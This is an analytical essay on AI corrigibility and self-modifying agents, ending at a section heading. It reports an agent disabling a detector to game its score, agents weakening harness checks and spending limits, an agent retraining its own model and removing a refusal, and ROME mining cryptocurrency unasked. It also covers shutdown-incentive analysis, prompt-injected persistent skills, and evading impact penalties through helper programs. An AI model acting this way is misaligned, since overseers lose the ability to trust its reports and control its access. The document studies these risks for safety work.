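A realistic agent protects a limit in its goal even when the user wants to change it. Suppose the user notices that the permitted folder contains signed contracts and wants to withdraw permission to use it. A version of the agent that stays out of the folder would do worse by the agent's present goal, so the agent has a reason to prevent the change. Everitt and colleagues list this among the realistic agent's remaining problems.

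Corrigibility is a system's disposition to accept correction, limits and shutdown by the people responsible for it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) requires a corrigible agent to tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, to refrain from manipulating or deceiving its programmers, and to repair broken safety measures or at least report them. The agent must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or creates new systems. Without this last requirement, an agent could obey its own shutdown button and still install a successor that has none. This could happen without any hostility, because the code that checks for the shutdown signal takes up space and time, and a rewrite for speed might leave it out.

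In a simple model of the problem, an agent acts once, observes whether someone has pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. It has a normal utility function, U_N, for its work, and a shutdown function, U_S, which rewards stopping. Simply switching from U_N to U_S when someone presses the button does not work. The agent has a reason to prevent the press if stopping gives it less utility than working, and a reason to provoke the press, possibly by doing harm, if stopping gives it more.

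Utility indifference is an attempt to balance the two. After a press, the agent receives U_S plus a correction that depends on its first action a:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The first term adds the utility the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second subtracts the utility it expects from U_S. Expected utility is then the same with or without a press, so the agent will not give up even a little utility to make a press more or less likely. If someone presses the button, the agent still shuts down, because the correction is already fixed by then and U_S alone determines the second action.

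Arbital's *Utility indifference* adds the aim that the AI should want to preserve the switch even when it can modify itself. The formula fails to achieve this. The table uses invented numbers to show the laptop agent choosing between two successors, one that listens for the stop command and one that leaves that code out and runs slightly faster.

| | Successor that stops on command | Successor that ignores the command |
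|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses the button | 10 | 10.01 |
| U_S if someone presses it | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction f | 10 | 1,010.01 |
| Total after a press | 10 | 10.01 |

The agent installs the successor that ignores the command. U_S assigns this choice a large penalty, but the correction cancels all of it. Soares and colleagues prove that even the smallest gain in U_N outweighs any loss in U_S. They add that Armstrong's version of the method avoids this failure but still leads agents to act on what amount to false beliefs.

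The formula also rewards a kind of self-deception, in which the agent arranges for its button to be pressed when the news is bad. In another example, the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected score from just watching is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button goes unpressed only on heads, and the correction gives it 10 either way, so it builds the arm. A laptop agent with this objective might arrange for the user to stop it whenever its tests fail.

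An agent ordered to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else could spend the whole budget repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. Soares and colleagues leave open how much an agent should spend on this, and conclude that the shutdown problem is unsolved. Their argument is about utility maximisers, whereas much of today's software stops reliably because it never considers alternatives. Being able to stop the current version of a self-modifying agent is poor evidence that the next version can be stopped.

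### The Löbian obstacle

An agent might try to settle the matter by proving that its successor is trustworthy before installing it. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, study how an agent can reason reliably about future versions that are much more intelligent than it is. For agents that rely on proofs, a result in logic known as Löb's theorem gets in the way, even if the successor reasons by exactly the same rules:

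1. The agent works in a formal system T, a set of axioms and rules of proof. It takes an action only after it has proved in T that the action is safe.
2. It wants to install a successor that follows the same rule in the same system T but finds proofs faster.
3. It cannot check each of the successor's future actions in advance, since doing so would take all the work that the successor is meant to do. It has to argue in general terms: the successor will act only if T proves the action safe, so the action will be safe.
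4. This argument needs the principle that whatever T proves safe really is safe.
5. Löb's theorem states that if T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true", then T can already prove S. Take S to be "deleting all the user's files is safe". If T contained the principle for this S, it would also prove that deleting the files is safe.
6. The same goes for every other false statement about safety. A sound system T therefore cannot contain the general principle, and the agent cannot complete the argument for its successor.

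The successor may be perfectly safe, but the agent has no proof of it. The Gödel machine can still make many rewrites, because proving that a sorting routine gives the same output in less time requires no trust in T's other proofs. The difficulty arises when a rewrite would replace the machine's proof searcher with another that will make its own decisions.

The agent could trust a successor that uses a weaker formal system, because a stronger system can often prove a weaker one reliable. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* mentions descending chains of these systems, where each can prove the next one consistent. But each successor can then prove less than its predecessor, which is a poor basis for self-improvement.

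Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) take another approach in *Understanding Trust*, building on Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They say a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them, so that they repeat from one version to the next like tiles on a floor. They prove that under certain conditions an agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers to modify itself, even if it does not know exactly what its later self will do.

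Those conditions are demanding. Each self-modification may change the agent's response to only one observation and may not trigger further modifications, whereas an ordinary edit to a harness changes the response to thousands of situations at once. The agent must also know how good its best future choice will be before it knows what that choice is, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it. They describe their proofs as sketches and the limits on self-modification as severe. Their result is good evidence that the obstacle can be overcome, but an engineer could not yet use it to approve a rewrite.

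A reader who commented on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about this line of research, preferred to assume that part of the learning algorithm, a fixed meta level, never changes. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes requiring a proof for every self-modification, so that properties of the whole system could be proved even as it changes. Both ideas suit a modest limit, such as staying inside the folder, better than they suit general good behaviour. A fixed checker could verify that a new harness never opens a file outside the folder, whatever the language model outputs. This requires a proof about what the harness code can do, not about whether the model's reasoning is sound. The proof would still depend on an accurate description of the operating system and on a checker that the agent cannot rewrite.

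### Impact penalties and the helper they miss

A designer could give the system a general reason to leave its surroundings alone, rather than list every limit, by adding an impact penalty to its objective. This term lowers the system's score for changes it makes to those surroundings. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed relative reachability, which penalises an agent for losing the ability to reach situations that it could have reached if it had done nothing. Deleting the only copy of a file would incur a large penalty, because no later action can bring the file back, while borrowing a processor for an hour would incur a small one.

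Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and two colleagues proposed in 2019, also counts gains in the agent's own power. Turner later led the work on the power-seeking theorems. The designer picks N auxiliary goals, which need not resemble the task, and the agent learns how well it could pursue each of them. In simplified form, an action a then scores

R(a) − (λ / N) × Σ |Q_i(a) − Q_i(∅)|

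R(a) is the ordinary reward and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Q_i(a) is how well the agent could pursue auxiliary goal i after taking action a, Σ sums the differences over all N goals, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the user's password manager is open and will lock in a minute. If the agent does nothing, it can achieve 2 on one auxiliary goal and 3 on another. If it copies a password that opens a cloud computing account, it can achieve 4 and 6. The average difference is 2.5. With λ = 1 and an ordinary reward of 1, copying the password scores −1.5, so the agent doesn't copy it. The formula does much less to keep the agent from using the idle graphics processor. An agent that does nothing now could start using the processor a moment later, so starting now hardly changes what it can achieve.

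Armstrong, who also co-wrote *Corrigibility*, objected that an agent may escape such a penalty by building a subagent, a separate system that acts for it. In the laptop example, the agent writes a helper program that copies the password, rents computing power and works on the agent's task. Because the helper never gives the agent the password or takes its orders, the agent itself can still achieve only 2 and 3 on the auxiliary goals. Its penalty is therefore zero, even though the helper is using the user's account. Relative reachability has a similar gap if it counts only what the agent can reach. A helper could rearrange all the user's files without adding to the penalty, as long as it would restore them when the agent asked.

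Soares and colleagues had already doubted that penalties could make an agent corrigible. They argued that a penalty for deception leaves the incentive to deceive in place and gives the agent a reason to look for methods that the definition does not cover. They compared adding such a penalty to fitting a cooling element to a toaster that burns the bread. The helper program is the same kind of loophole, and self-modification makes it easier to find because each successor is already a separate piece of software. If the formula refers to the version now running, the agent can leave the penalized actions to the next one. The realistic agent's care for its goal does not close the loophole, because the agent preserves the penalty as written.

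One possible reply is to count every helper's abilities together with the agent's. The designer then needs a definition of a helper that covers a scheduled script, a successor and a person the agent hires online, but not every program the user runs. Banning the agent from building new programs would make that definition unnecessary, but it would also end self-improvement. Defenders of the penalties can fairly point out that the helper has to be sophisticated and that a weak agent is unlikely to design one. The early experiments can't show how likely it is, because their agents could move around small grid worlds and push objects but could not write software.

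A more promising reply is to measure changes on the host rather than what the agent or its helper is able to do. An operating system can record which files programs open, how many processes they start and how much data they send. A penalty based on those records would cover the helper's actions as well as the agent's. It would still miss a helper running on someone else's computer, such as the one the agent could rent with the copied password.

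## What happens when a limit sits in code the system can edit?

In the examples so far, an agent removed a check because doing so served its goal. An improvement loop can remove a check even if the agent has no goal of its own. Suppose the check that keeps the laptop agent in its folder is part of the harness, and the loop may rewrite the harness. If the check lowers the agent's score, the loop will favour a version without it, regardless of why the language model wrote that edit.

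### How selection removes a limit

Whether a limit survives depends on how it affects the score. If the limit lowers the score, the loop tends to keep versions that lack it. If it raises the score, for example by stopping the agent from overwriting files it needs for a test, the loop discards versions without it because they fail. If it doesn't affect the score, nothing in the loop protects it, and an edit that tidies the file may delete it by accident. Limits on access rarely raise a score, because they prevent harms that the tests don't measure.

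Chance also matters because test scores are noisy. An agent that solves about half of 60 tasks has a score with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. A single test therefore can't distinguish a check that lowers the score by one point from a check that doesn't lower it at all.

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, call this problem the optimizer-optimizee collapse. The optimizer is the procedure that makes and selects changes, and the optimizee is what it changes. Ordinary security separates a system from the mechanism that restrains it, but that separation disappears when the optimizer can edit both. Their example is a safety filter that slows a system down or rejects some high-scoring outputs. Removing the filter raises the score, so selection favours the version without it.

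A check can also weaken gradually. Each version may loosen it so slightly that a user who reviews only the latest edit sees nothing unusual, but comparing the current version with the one from ten generations earlier would show that the check no longer works.

The argument assumes that the loop can edit the code that holds the limit, and that removing the limit does not affect the score. The first assumption does not hold for every part of every self-evolving agent, though Lin and colleagues sometimes write as if it did. MOSS, for example, has a supervising process outside the container it rewrites. Lin and colleagues do accept that the problem is milder where the designer keeps control of the outer loop, and most serious where a system can rewrite the procedure that edits it.

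### OpenClaw and Hermes

The survey also compares two assistants, OpenClaw and Hermes. OpenClaw learns through optional plugins and queues each new capability until the user approves it. Hermes reviews its recent experience in the background every few turns and saves what it learns as new skills in executable code. A security scanner checks any skills Hermes installs from a shared hub, but by default it doesn't check the ones Hermes writes itself.

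Lin and colleagues wrote 40 attack scenarios, ten each against integrity, confidentiality, availability and privacy, and ran each one three times with GPT-5. In one, the assistant retrieved a document that contained a hidden instruction. The background review turned the instruction into a skill that did ordinary work but could also leak credentials. In an assistant that doesn't modify itself, the instruction would have lost its effect when the session ended, but the skill remained available in later sessions.

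All 40 attacks persisted when they went through Hermes's background review. The scanner on the hub route blocked only one of the 40 and partly detected three more. OpenClaw's approval queue held back all 40.

The first result was almost guaranteed, because the scanner was off on that route and the survey defines Hermes's type of design partly by this exemption. The other two results are more informative. The scanner missed nearly everything even when it ran, while the queue worked without detecting anything because it treated every new capability the same way. But the experiment did not test what users would approve, and a user who accepts every request would let all 40 attacks in.

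The comparison covers two products and one model, and the products differ in more than their approach to learning. Some of the figures also conflict. Hermes exposes 3.5 times as many parts of its attack map as OpenClaw according to the survey's abstract, but twice as many according to its conclusion. The conclusion also states that the scanner blocked five of eight attacks. More importantly, the researchers supplied the attacks, so the experiment shows that a bad change can last, but not that selection alone would remove a limit.

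### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a better test of selection, because nobody was attacking it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaces his proofs with test scores. The Self-Taught Optimizer of 2023 used one agent to generate others and updated that agent according to how well they did. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent that solves the tasks also rewrites itself.

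The system starts with one coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Each iteration works as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A higher score makes an agent more likely to be picked, and having more offspring makes it less likely, but every agent keeps some chance.
2. The parent's test logs serve as the basis for a proposal for one new feature.
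3. The parent adds that feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 iterations, the system solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to existing software, up from 20% at the start. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same. Two simpler versions of the system did worse. In one, the original agent made every edit, and the other kept only the latest working agent. The improved harness also helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19% of the tasks with the original harness and 59.5% with the new one.

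On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. This result is less certain because Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, found that the system's code accidentally gave the agents access to the answers to Polyglot-style tasks. It is unclear whether the older models in the original runs used them.

The archive's entry rule does not require agents to keep their limits, so an agent that has lost one can enter the archive and become a parent, even if its score is poor. The archive also keeps older agents that still have the limit, so a person who notices the loss can go back to one of them. The system can edit everything that makes up the coding agent, but it cannot edit the archive's rules or the way it picks parents.

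Zhang and colleagues also tried to use the system to correct a fault in language models, which sometimes claim to have used a tool when they haven't. They scored agents partly with a check that detected such claims. One agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 by disabling the detection, without correcting the fault. We can't infer from a single case how often this happens, but it shows that scoring agents on a safety property may not protect that property if they can edit something the measurement depends on. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving such systems a part they cannot modify, which can evaluate and halt the rest.

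### Tampering in real runs

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) provide a larger body of evidence in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*. They define harness tampering as a change to the harness that makes an agent look better without making it more capable, or that breaks a condition the harness should satisfy. The definition doesn't refer to intent, so an accidental change can count.

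They classify each case by where it occurs and which obligation it violates. A case can occur in the code that runs, evaluates, or selects a version, records the results, or passes material to later iterations. The table lists the seven obligations, with invented examples from the laptop.

| Obligation | What must hold | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A score measures what it claims to measure | A score for accuracy reflects only speed |
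| Representational fidelity | Records match what happened | The log shows one process, but two ran |
| Procedural integrity | Decisions follow the set procedure | A new version goes live without its tests |
| Access boundaries | Actions stay within what is permitted | The agent reads a file outside the folder |
| Protected artifacts | Protected files keep their contents | The test files change |
| Provenance | Results belong to the right version and source | A new version carries its predecessor's score |
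| Completeness | Nothing required is missing | The total leaves out failed tasks |

Real changes to a harness come without reliable labels, so Wang and colleagues made their own. They took recorded changes from three self-improving systems and had a language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, insert one to five pairs of edits into each. Both edits in a pair were in the same place and appeared to serve the same purpose, but only one violated an obligation, so an auditor could not succeed just by recognising the model's style. The evaluation had two tasks, judging a given edit and finding the tampered edits in a whole change, with about 1,800 samples for each.

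Judging edits was easier than finding the tampered ones. The best model, Claude Opus 5, judged 90.4% of the edits correctly, while models with no special training found between 25% and 87% of the tampered edits. For the audit of real runs, Wang and colleagues chose a cheaper model, GPT 5.6 Luna, which had found 74.9% of the tampered edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones.

They applied it to the published records of five systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine and HyperAgents edit themselves over many iterations. In ADAS, a fixed agent designs other agents, and AFlow searches for better workflows. ScientistOne is an automated research system that changes its workspace rather than its own harness.

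| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Average findings carried by the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Records too incomplete to trace |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

In the two long-running systems, findings often persisted. Some appeared within the first ten iterations and were still in the final best agent after 80 to 100 iterations.

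These figures count what a model flagged, not confirmed tampering. The false-positive rate applies to each edit, and one iteration may contain many. If errors were independent, the auditor would flag a clean iteration of ten edits 48% of the time. The true figure is probably lower for ordinary edits, because the harmless edits in the test closely resembled tampered ones. Wang and colleagues checked some of the auditor's output by hand, but the percentages are still a poor basis for ranking the systems.

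The results also only partly fit the survey's theory. Lin and colleagues expect a milder problem in ADAS and AFlow, where the designer controls the outer loop, but ADAS had the highest share of flagged iterations. ScientistOne also had findings, although it did not rewrite its own harness.

Most of the leading categories concern testing and record-keeping. Half the findings in HyperAgents were breaches of procedure, and nearly half of those in AFlow concerned provenance. The audit is therefore better evidence that loops loosen the rules people use to judge them than that they loosen limits on a user's files. These rules and limits can overlap, since a 20-dollar spending limit depends on an accurate record of what the agent has spent.

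### Contamination across generations

Zhang and colleagues reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents their system produced, but a self-modifying agent can pick up a harmful habit from its tests. Roesner and Kohno started from a 1984 lecture by Ken Thompson about a compiler that secretly inserted a flaw into its output. A compiler is a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. Thompson's compiler also inserted the same trick into new versions of itself, so recompiling from clean source code did not remove it.

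Roesner and Kohno gave three self-modifying coding agents a poisoned benchmark that rewarded code without a standard security check on web connections. They then gave the resulting agents ordinary tasks that did not call for removing the check. In every poisoned run, SICA and HyperAgents left the check out of all 30 solutions. Agents trained on a clean version of the benchmark always kept it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine was harder to contaminate. Its standard instructions are to make general improvements rather than fixes for particular tasks, and early trials produced no harmful tool. The attack worked only after the researchers changed those instructions, and with only one of three models. This supports careful design, although its developers wrote the original instruction to avoid overspecialisation, not for security.

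The researchers then let one contaminated agent from each system continue to evolve on different tests. The table shows how many of 30 solutions to ordinary tasks still had the flaw.

| Tests used afterwards | Darwin Gödel Machine (altered) | SICA | HyperAgents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned benchmark | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| A clean version of it | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark with one relevant task added | 27 | 30 | 30 |
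| Tests designed against this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Only tests designed with knowledge of the poison made much difference, and they removed the harmful instruction completely only in HyperAgents. The clean benchmark didn't penalise the flaw, so the loop didn't select against it. Likewise, further rounds of improvement won't restore a lost limit unless a test detects that it is missing or an edit happens to bring it back.

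Review by other language models did not reliably block harmful changes. SICA sends each proposed change to three language-model reviewers, each with its own instructions. In the runs with Qwen3.5, all three endorsed the harmful change as a way to raise the score. In the run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent described the change as bad security practice and proposed softening it, but the reviewers asked only for simpler wording, and the change stayed. When Roesner and Kohno added a reviewer instructed to veto security problems, it approved the first harmful proposal and rejected the second.

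### How long does a limit last?

A small risk per edit adds up over many edits. Suppose each edit has a 1% chance of removing the folder check, and a removed check never comes back. The probability that the check survives n edits is 0.99^n, which falls below half after 69 edits and is about 45% after 80. For a 95% chance of surviving all 80, the risk per edit would have to be no more than about 0.064%, or one in 1,560.

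The 1% figure is invented. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the edits are independent, so a check that has survived 50 edits faces the same risk from the next one as from the first. But the risk probably differs between systems. If half of them face a 2% risk per edit and the other half none, the average risk at the start is still 1%, but about 60% of the checks survive 80 edits. The risk may also rise over time if the loop runs out of easier gains and starts to edit the code around the check.

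A limit's chance of surviving also depends on the number of edits. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 iterations, but its agents form a branching tree, so far fewer than 80 edits may separate the best agent from the first. If 20 edits separate them, the limit has an 82% chance of surviving.

Selection and review can change the result much more. In the table, each proposed edit again has a 1% chance of removing the check.

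| How the loop treats edits | Risk per round | Chance that the check survives 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps every edit | 1% | 45% |
| A reviewer stops half of the removals | 0.5% | 67% |
| A reviewer stops nine in ten removals | 0.1% | 92% |
| It picks the best of ten edits, and a removal always scores highest | 9.6% | 0.03% |
| A reliable test fails every version without the check | 0% | 100% |

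In the fourth row, the loop has ten chances per round to find a version without the check, and it always keeps that version. Searching harder for improvements therefore also makes the loop more likely to remove a limit that lowers performance. The rows with a reviewer are for a loop that doesn't adapt. If the agent learns why the reviewer rejected an edit and tries again, later attempts may be more likely to get through.

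Lin and colleagues apply similar arithmetic to gradual weakening. If compliance with safety rules falls by 1% per generation, about 40% of it is gone after 50 generations. In their example, every system loses part of its protection, whereas in the folder example some systems lose the whole check and others keep it intact.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Instead of relying on chance, the user could verify each new version before it runs. Some writers on AI safety argue that this is impossible in principle, citing a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what programs compute rather than how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

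The folder limit illustrates why, if we count opening a file as part of a program's output:

1. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever open a file outside the folder.
2. Take any program P that only calculates and opens no files.
3. Write a new program that first runs P and, if P finishes, opens a private file.
4. The new program opens the private file only if P finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any such P will ever finish.
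5. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs. The checker therefore cannot exist.

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that gives the correct answer for every program, but some programs can still be verified. For example, a program with no instruction for opening files will never open a private one. A practical checker can also reject any edit it can't prove safe. It will reject some harmless edits, but it need never accept a harmful one if its description of the machine is accurate.

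Restricting the edits makes verification easier still. Suppose every file operation goes through one small routine that accepts only paths inside the folder, and the loop is allowed to edit the prompts but not the routine or the code that calls it. One proof about the routine then covers every later version. If the loop is allowed to rewrite the routine too, each rewrite needs a new proof.

The Gödel machine combines self-modification with proof, but its proofs protect only its utility function. Schmidhuber notes in his survey *2006* (2007) that it may destroy its own proof searcher if it has proved that this raises utility. For language-model agents, Lin and colleagues point to SEVerA, a 2026 system, as a first step towards verified self-modification. They think the hardest case is a system whose verifier can also change.

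The practical difference between a self-modifying program and a fixed one is how often someone has to check it. One successful proof can cover a fixed program for as long as its code and environment stay the same, but a self-modifying program needs a new proof whenever an edit changes something the old one relied on. Rice's theorem can't explain why a self-modifying system needs firmer limits, because it also applies to programs that never modify themselves.

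The user can also enforce the limit without predicting what the program will do. A check can examine each request to open a file as it arrives and refuse it if the file is outside the folder. But this protection lasts only if the loop can't edit the check.

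## Have AI systems taken or changed resources they were not given?

Researchers have reported AI systems that took over disk space, replaced a model that other software relied on, mined cryptocurrency on a company's processors and tried to extend their own time limits. Each case supports part of the argument for firmer limits on self-modifying systems. The system that took disk space was in an improvement loop, but its instructions called for the space. The system that mined cryptocurrency did so without being asked, but it was not rewriting itself. The agent that replaced a model comes closest to the laptop example, because it ran on that model and nobody had told it to make the change, but it acted in a test environment and not on a user's machine.

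### A loop that selected for disk space

*Survival is the Only Reward* (Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues, 2026) describes an improvement loop that measures success only by disk space. The agent was Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small model that anyone can download and run, with about 7 billion weights. It worked in a network of containers that imitated real Linux computers, with folders, permissions and passwords. It started in one container and had to find its own way into the others. It was told to find and free up space for future backups.

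A run went as follows:

1. The model wrote and ran code to learn something new about its surroundings.
2. It listed strategies for gaining space.
3. It wrote and ran code for one of those strategies.
4. If any code failed, the harness returned the error, and the model had three attempts to fix it.
5. If the run ended with a net gain in space, the harness kept every prompt and reply from it as training data.

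Each version of the model produced 4,500 prompts and replies for training. The researchers added 500 from an older dataset so that the model would not lose its other skills, then trained an add-on to the original weights. The retrained model produced the next set of prompts and replies. Early rounds took five to seven days, and later ones took 10 to 15 hours.

The researchers ran three copies of the model through 13 versions each and named the lineages Terese, Miri and Katalin. All three had the same treatment up to version 5. After that, they differed in their retraining data. The table shows the average space gained per run, in megabytes.

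| Lineage | Data used from version 6 | Training runs, version 1 | Training runs, highest | Training runs, version 13 | Separate tests, version 1 | Separate tests, version 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terese | All earlier data | 3,678 | 28,664 (version 7) | 23,758 | 5,211 ± 2,275 | 25,570 ± 914 |
| Miri | The three latest sets | 5,703 | 16,223 (version 13) | 16,223 | 5,697 ± 2,874 | 14,938 ± 3,240 |
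| Katalin | The three best sets | 6,549 | 20,943 (version 5) | 6,349 | 7,293 ± 479 | 9,506 ± 2,165 |

The next version was trained on data from the training runs but not from the separate tests. Each test had three sets of 100 runs, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

In the training runs, Terese's share of all the space in the network rose from 2.5% to 19.2% by version 7 and then declined. The decline may have been chance, because it does not appear in the separate tests, where version 7 gained 20,177 megabytes per run and version 13 gained more. In those tests, one early round of retraining raised Terese from 5,211 megabytes to 18,081, a larger increase than the next 11 rounds produced together.

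Katalin's average in the separate tests fell from 17,491 megabytes in version 11 to 9,773 in version 12, and version 13 did no better. Dodgson and colleagues think that training on isolated peak results weakened the ordinary skills the model needed to combine its strategies. They treat version 13's poor result as a sign that the decline was real. But versions 12 and 13 learned from the same three datasets, so the second result is closer to a repeat of the first than to a further decline. The paper also defines the "best" sets in two ways, by the space gained and by the share of code that ran.

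We can't learn much from the differences between lineages, because there was only one for each method. At version 5, when all three had still been treated the same way, Terese gained 18,575 megabytes per run and Miri only 10,892, so chance can produce a large gap. The rise in Terese is too large and too consistent to dismiss as chance, and it carried over to Windows containers, where version 13 gained 23,756 megabytes per run and the original model 6,117. Terese did not get better at programming in general, as its score on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, fell from 77.6% to 75.6%.

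The experiment shows that an improvement loop can make an agent almost five times as good at taking a resource, if taking it counts as success. It is not evidence that an agent will develop an aim to acquire resources without being asked, because the prompt asked for space. The containers also held nobody's real files.

Dodgson and colleagues argue that the model can't game real disk space the way it can game a test score. But their loop measured only the space, and a user who asks for space for backups presumably also wants to keep the files worth backing up. If the agent damaged the network so badly that it stopped working, the researchers generated a new one, which a user with one laptop can't do.

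The loop also strengthened a habit of failing at the first attempt, which nobody had asked for. From version 6 onwards, none of Terese's code worked the first time in the training runs, although the share of all its code that ran rose from 21% in version 1 to about 85% by version 13. Dodgson and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to fail deliberately, because error messages gave it information and extra attempts. A simpler explanation may be the way the harness collected training data. It kept every prompt and reply from a successful run, so a run that began with a failure added more examples than one that worked immediately, and the next version learned from more examples of failing first. On either explanation, the loop reinforced something that merely accompanied success, and it could reinforce unrequested resource use in the same way if successful runs happened to include it.

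### An agent that replaced the model it ran on

Dodgson and colleagues ran the retraining themselves, but in an experiment published in September 2026, an agent chose to retrain a model and did so. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes the experiment, by Irregular, a laboratory that studies the security of AI systems. One running copy of an open-weights model powered a coding agent, and another powered an application that the agent maintained. Both copies loaded the same weights file. Irregular considers this arrangement increasingly relevant as organisations host their own models to save money and keep control of their data.

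The application translated plain requests into kelp, a query language that the researchers had invented, and initially got none of the test queries right. According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, the agent was told that users kept getting wrong answers on kelp queries, that it should make sure the assistant handled them, and that it had full shell access. The instructions did not mention training. The agent had access to the application's code, tools for testing and training, the model weights, and the system for deploying a new model.

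The agent decided that the model was causing the errors, retrained it and put the new version into service. It did this to fix the application, but the agent ran on the same weights file, so the retraining also changed every later session of the agent.

Irregular found that the agent's surroundings strongly affected whether it proposed retraining. Agents were more likely to propose it when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when they had a clear way to fix the application's own code. Capable models proposed retraining even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, although they were less reliable at completing the whole update. No model could have learned the invented language, kelp, beforehand, which probably made retraining more attractive than usual. In ordinary maintenance, the model often knows the language already and the fault lies in the surrounding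 software.

It is debatable whether the agent exceeded its authority. It didn't break through any barrier, and an engineer with the same instructions might also have considered retraining part of the job. Irregular accepts that training and deploying a model can each be legitimate, but notes that nobody had separately authorised the lasting changes the two produced together. The question stays open when the user specifies only the desired result. The user would have to say whether the agent may change the model, and whether someone must approve a new version before other software uses it.

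In one of two further tests of what such an update can carry with it, the researchers planted six invented values in the training material, including an access key, an email address and a home address. TechRadar reports that the retrained model could reproduce those three without access to the original data. This would make it hard for a laptop user to withdraw a permission. If the agent has retrained its model on a folder of private letters, the user can delete the folder or block the agent's access to it, but the retrained model may still be able to repeat parts of the letters. Any other program that uses the model could then reveal them too.

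In the other test, the researchers had trained the model to refuse questions about certain fictional competitors. They told the agent that the application was refusing too many questions, and the agent retrained the model, which removed this refusal. The complaint gave the agent a reason to reduce refusals, but the deliberate restriction was stored in the same weights as any accidental ones. Because the agent was free to change those weights, it could remove the restriction, just as a system could remove a folder check from a harness it can edit.

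This risk arises mainly when the model runs on the laptop, because the agent may then be able to retrain it. The idle graphics processor would be the obvious hardware to use.

### Cryptocurrency mining during training

*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on the AI model ROME, describes how the model used some of the processors allotted for its training to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations for a digital currency's network in return for new coins. ROME is an open-source model for agents, based on Alibaba's Qwen3. Its developers trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts at tasks and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

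The developers learned of it early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which filters network traffic, reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. These included attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like mining. The developers first suspected a wrong setting or an intruder, but the alerts recurred at irregular times over several runs. When they compared the times with their training records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the model was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the model had started those actions itself. It had also opened a connection to an outside address that could have given someone remote access to a server.

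No prompt asked for the mining or the connection, and the tasks did not require them. The mining took computing power away from training and raised costs, and the developers also saw a legal risk. The computing power belonged to the organisation training the model, and no outside user lost anything. The account gives no figures for the computing power diverted, the number of episodes or the amount mined.

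ROME is much better evidence of an AI system using resources unasked than the disk-space experiment, but it is weak evidence about self-modification. The developers' training program was changing the model's weights, and ROME was not rewriting its own code or deciding which version to keep. A model with fixed weights and the same access might have done the same thing, and the account includes no comparison with such a model.

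The cause is also uncertain. *Let It Flow* calls the actions "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. In Omohundro's argument, a system acquires money because money helps it reach its goal. Coins would not obviously have helped ROME complete a programming task or raise its score, and the developers do not explain how they could have. The model may instead have repeated a pattern from its training data, or followed something in the material it was working on, since its developers built tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories. Or it may have tried many actions during training, and the scoring did not penalise this one. An unexplained action costs the owner just as much, but it is weaker evidence for the theory that capable systems will seek resources to reach their goals.

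The case suggests that a useful limit would have to cover what the processors are used for. The developers had already set them aside for ROME's training, and the model used them for mining instead, so a cap on their number might not have prevented it. Checking purpose is difficult because mining and training both look like heavy computation. The network traffic was easier to recognise. The training platform already restricted what each isolated environment could reach, but the traffic still got far enough to trigger the firewall, a separate system outside the model's control. Afterwards, the developers built training examples of safe behaviour in similar situations. Training on these may make a model less likely to mine, but the effect is stored in its weights, so later training could weaken it.

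### Time limits, storage and runaway processes

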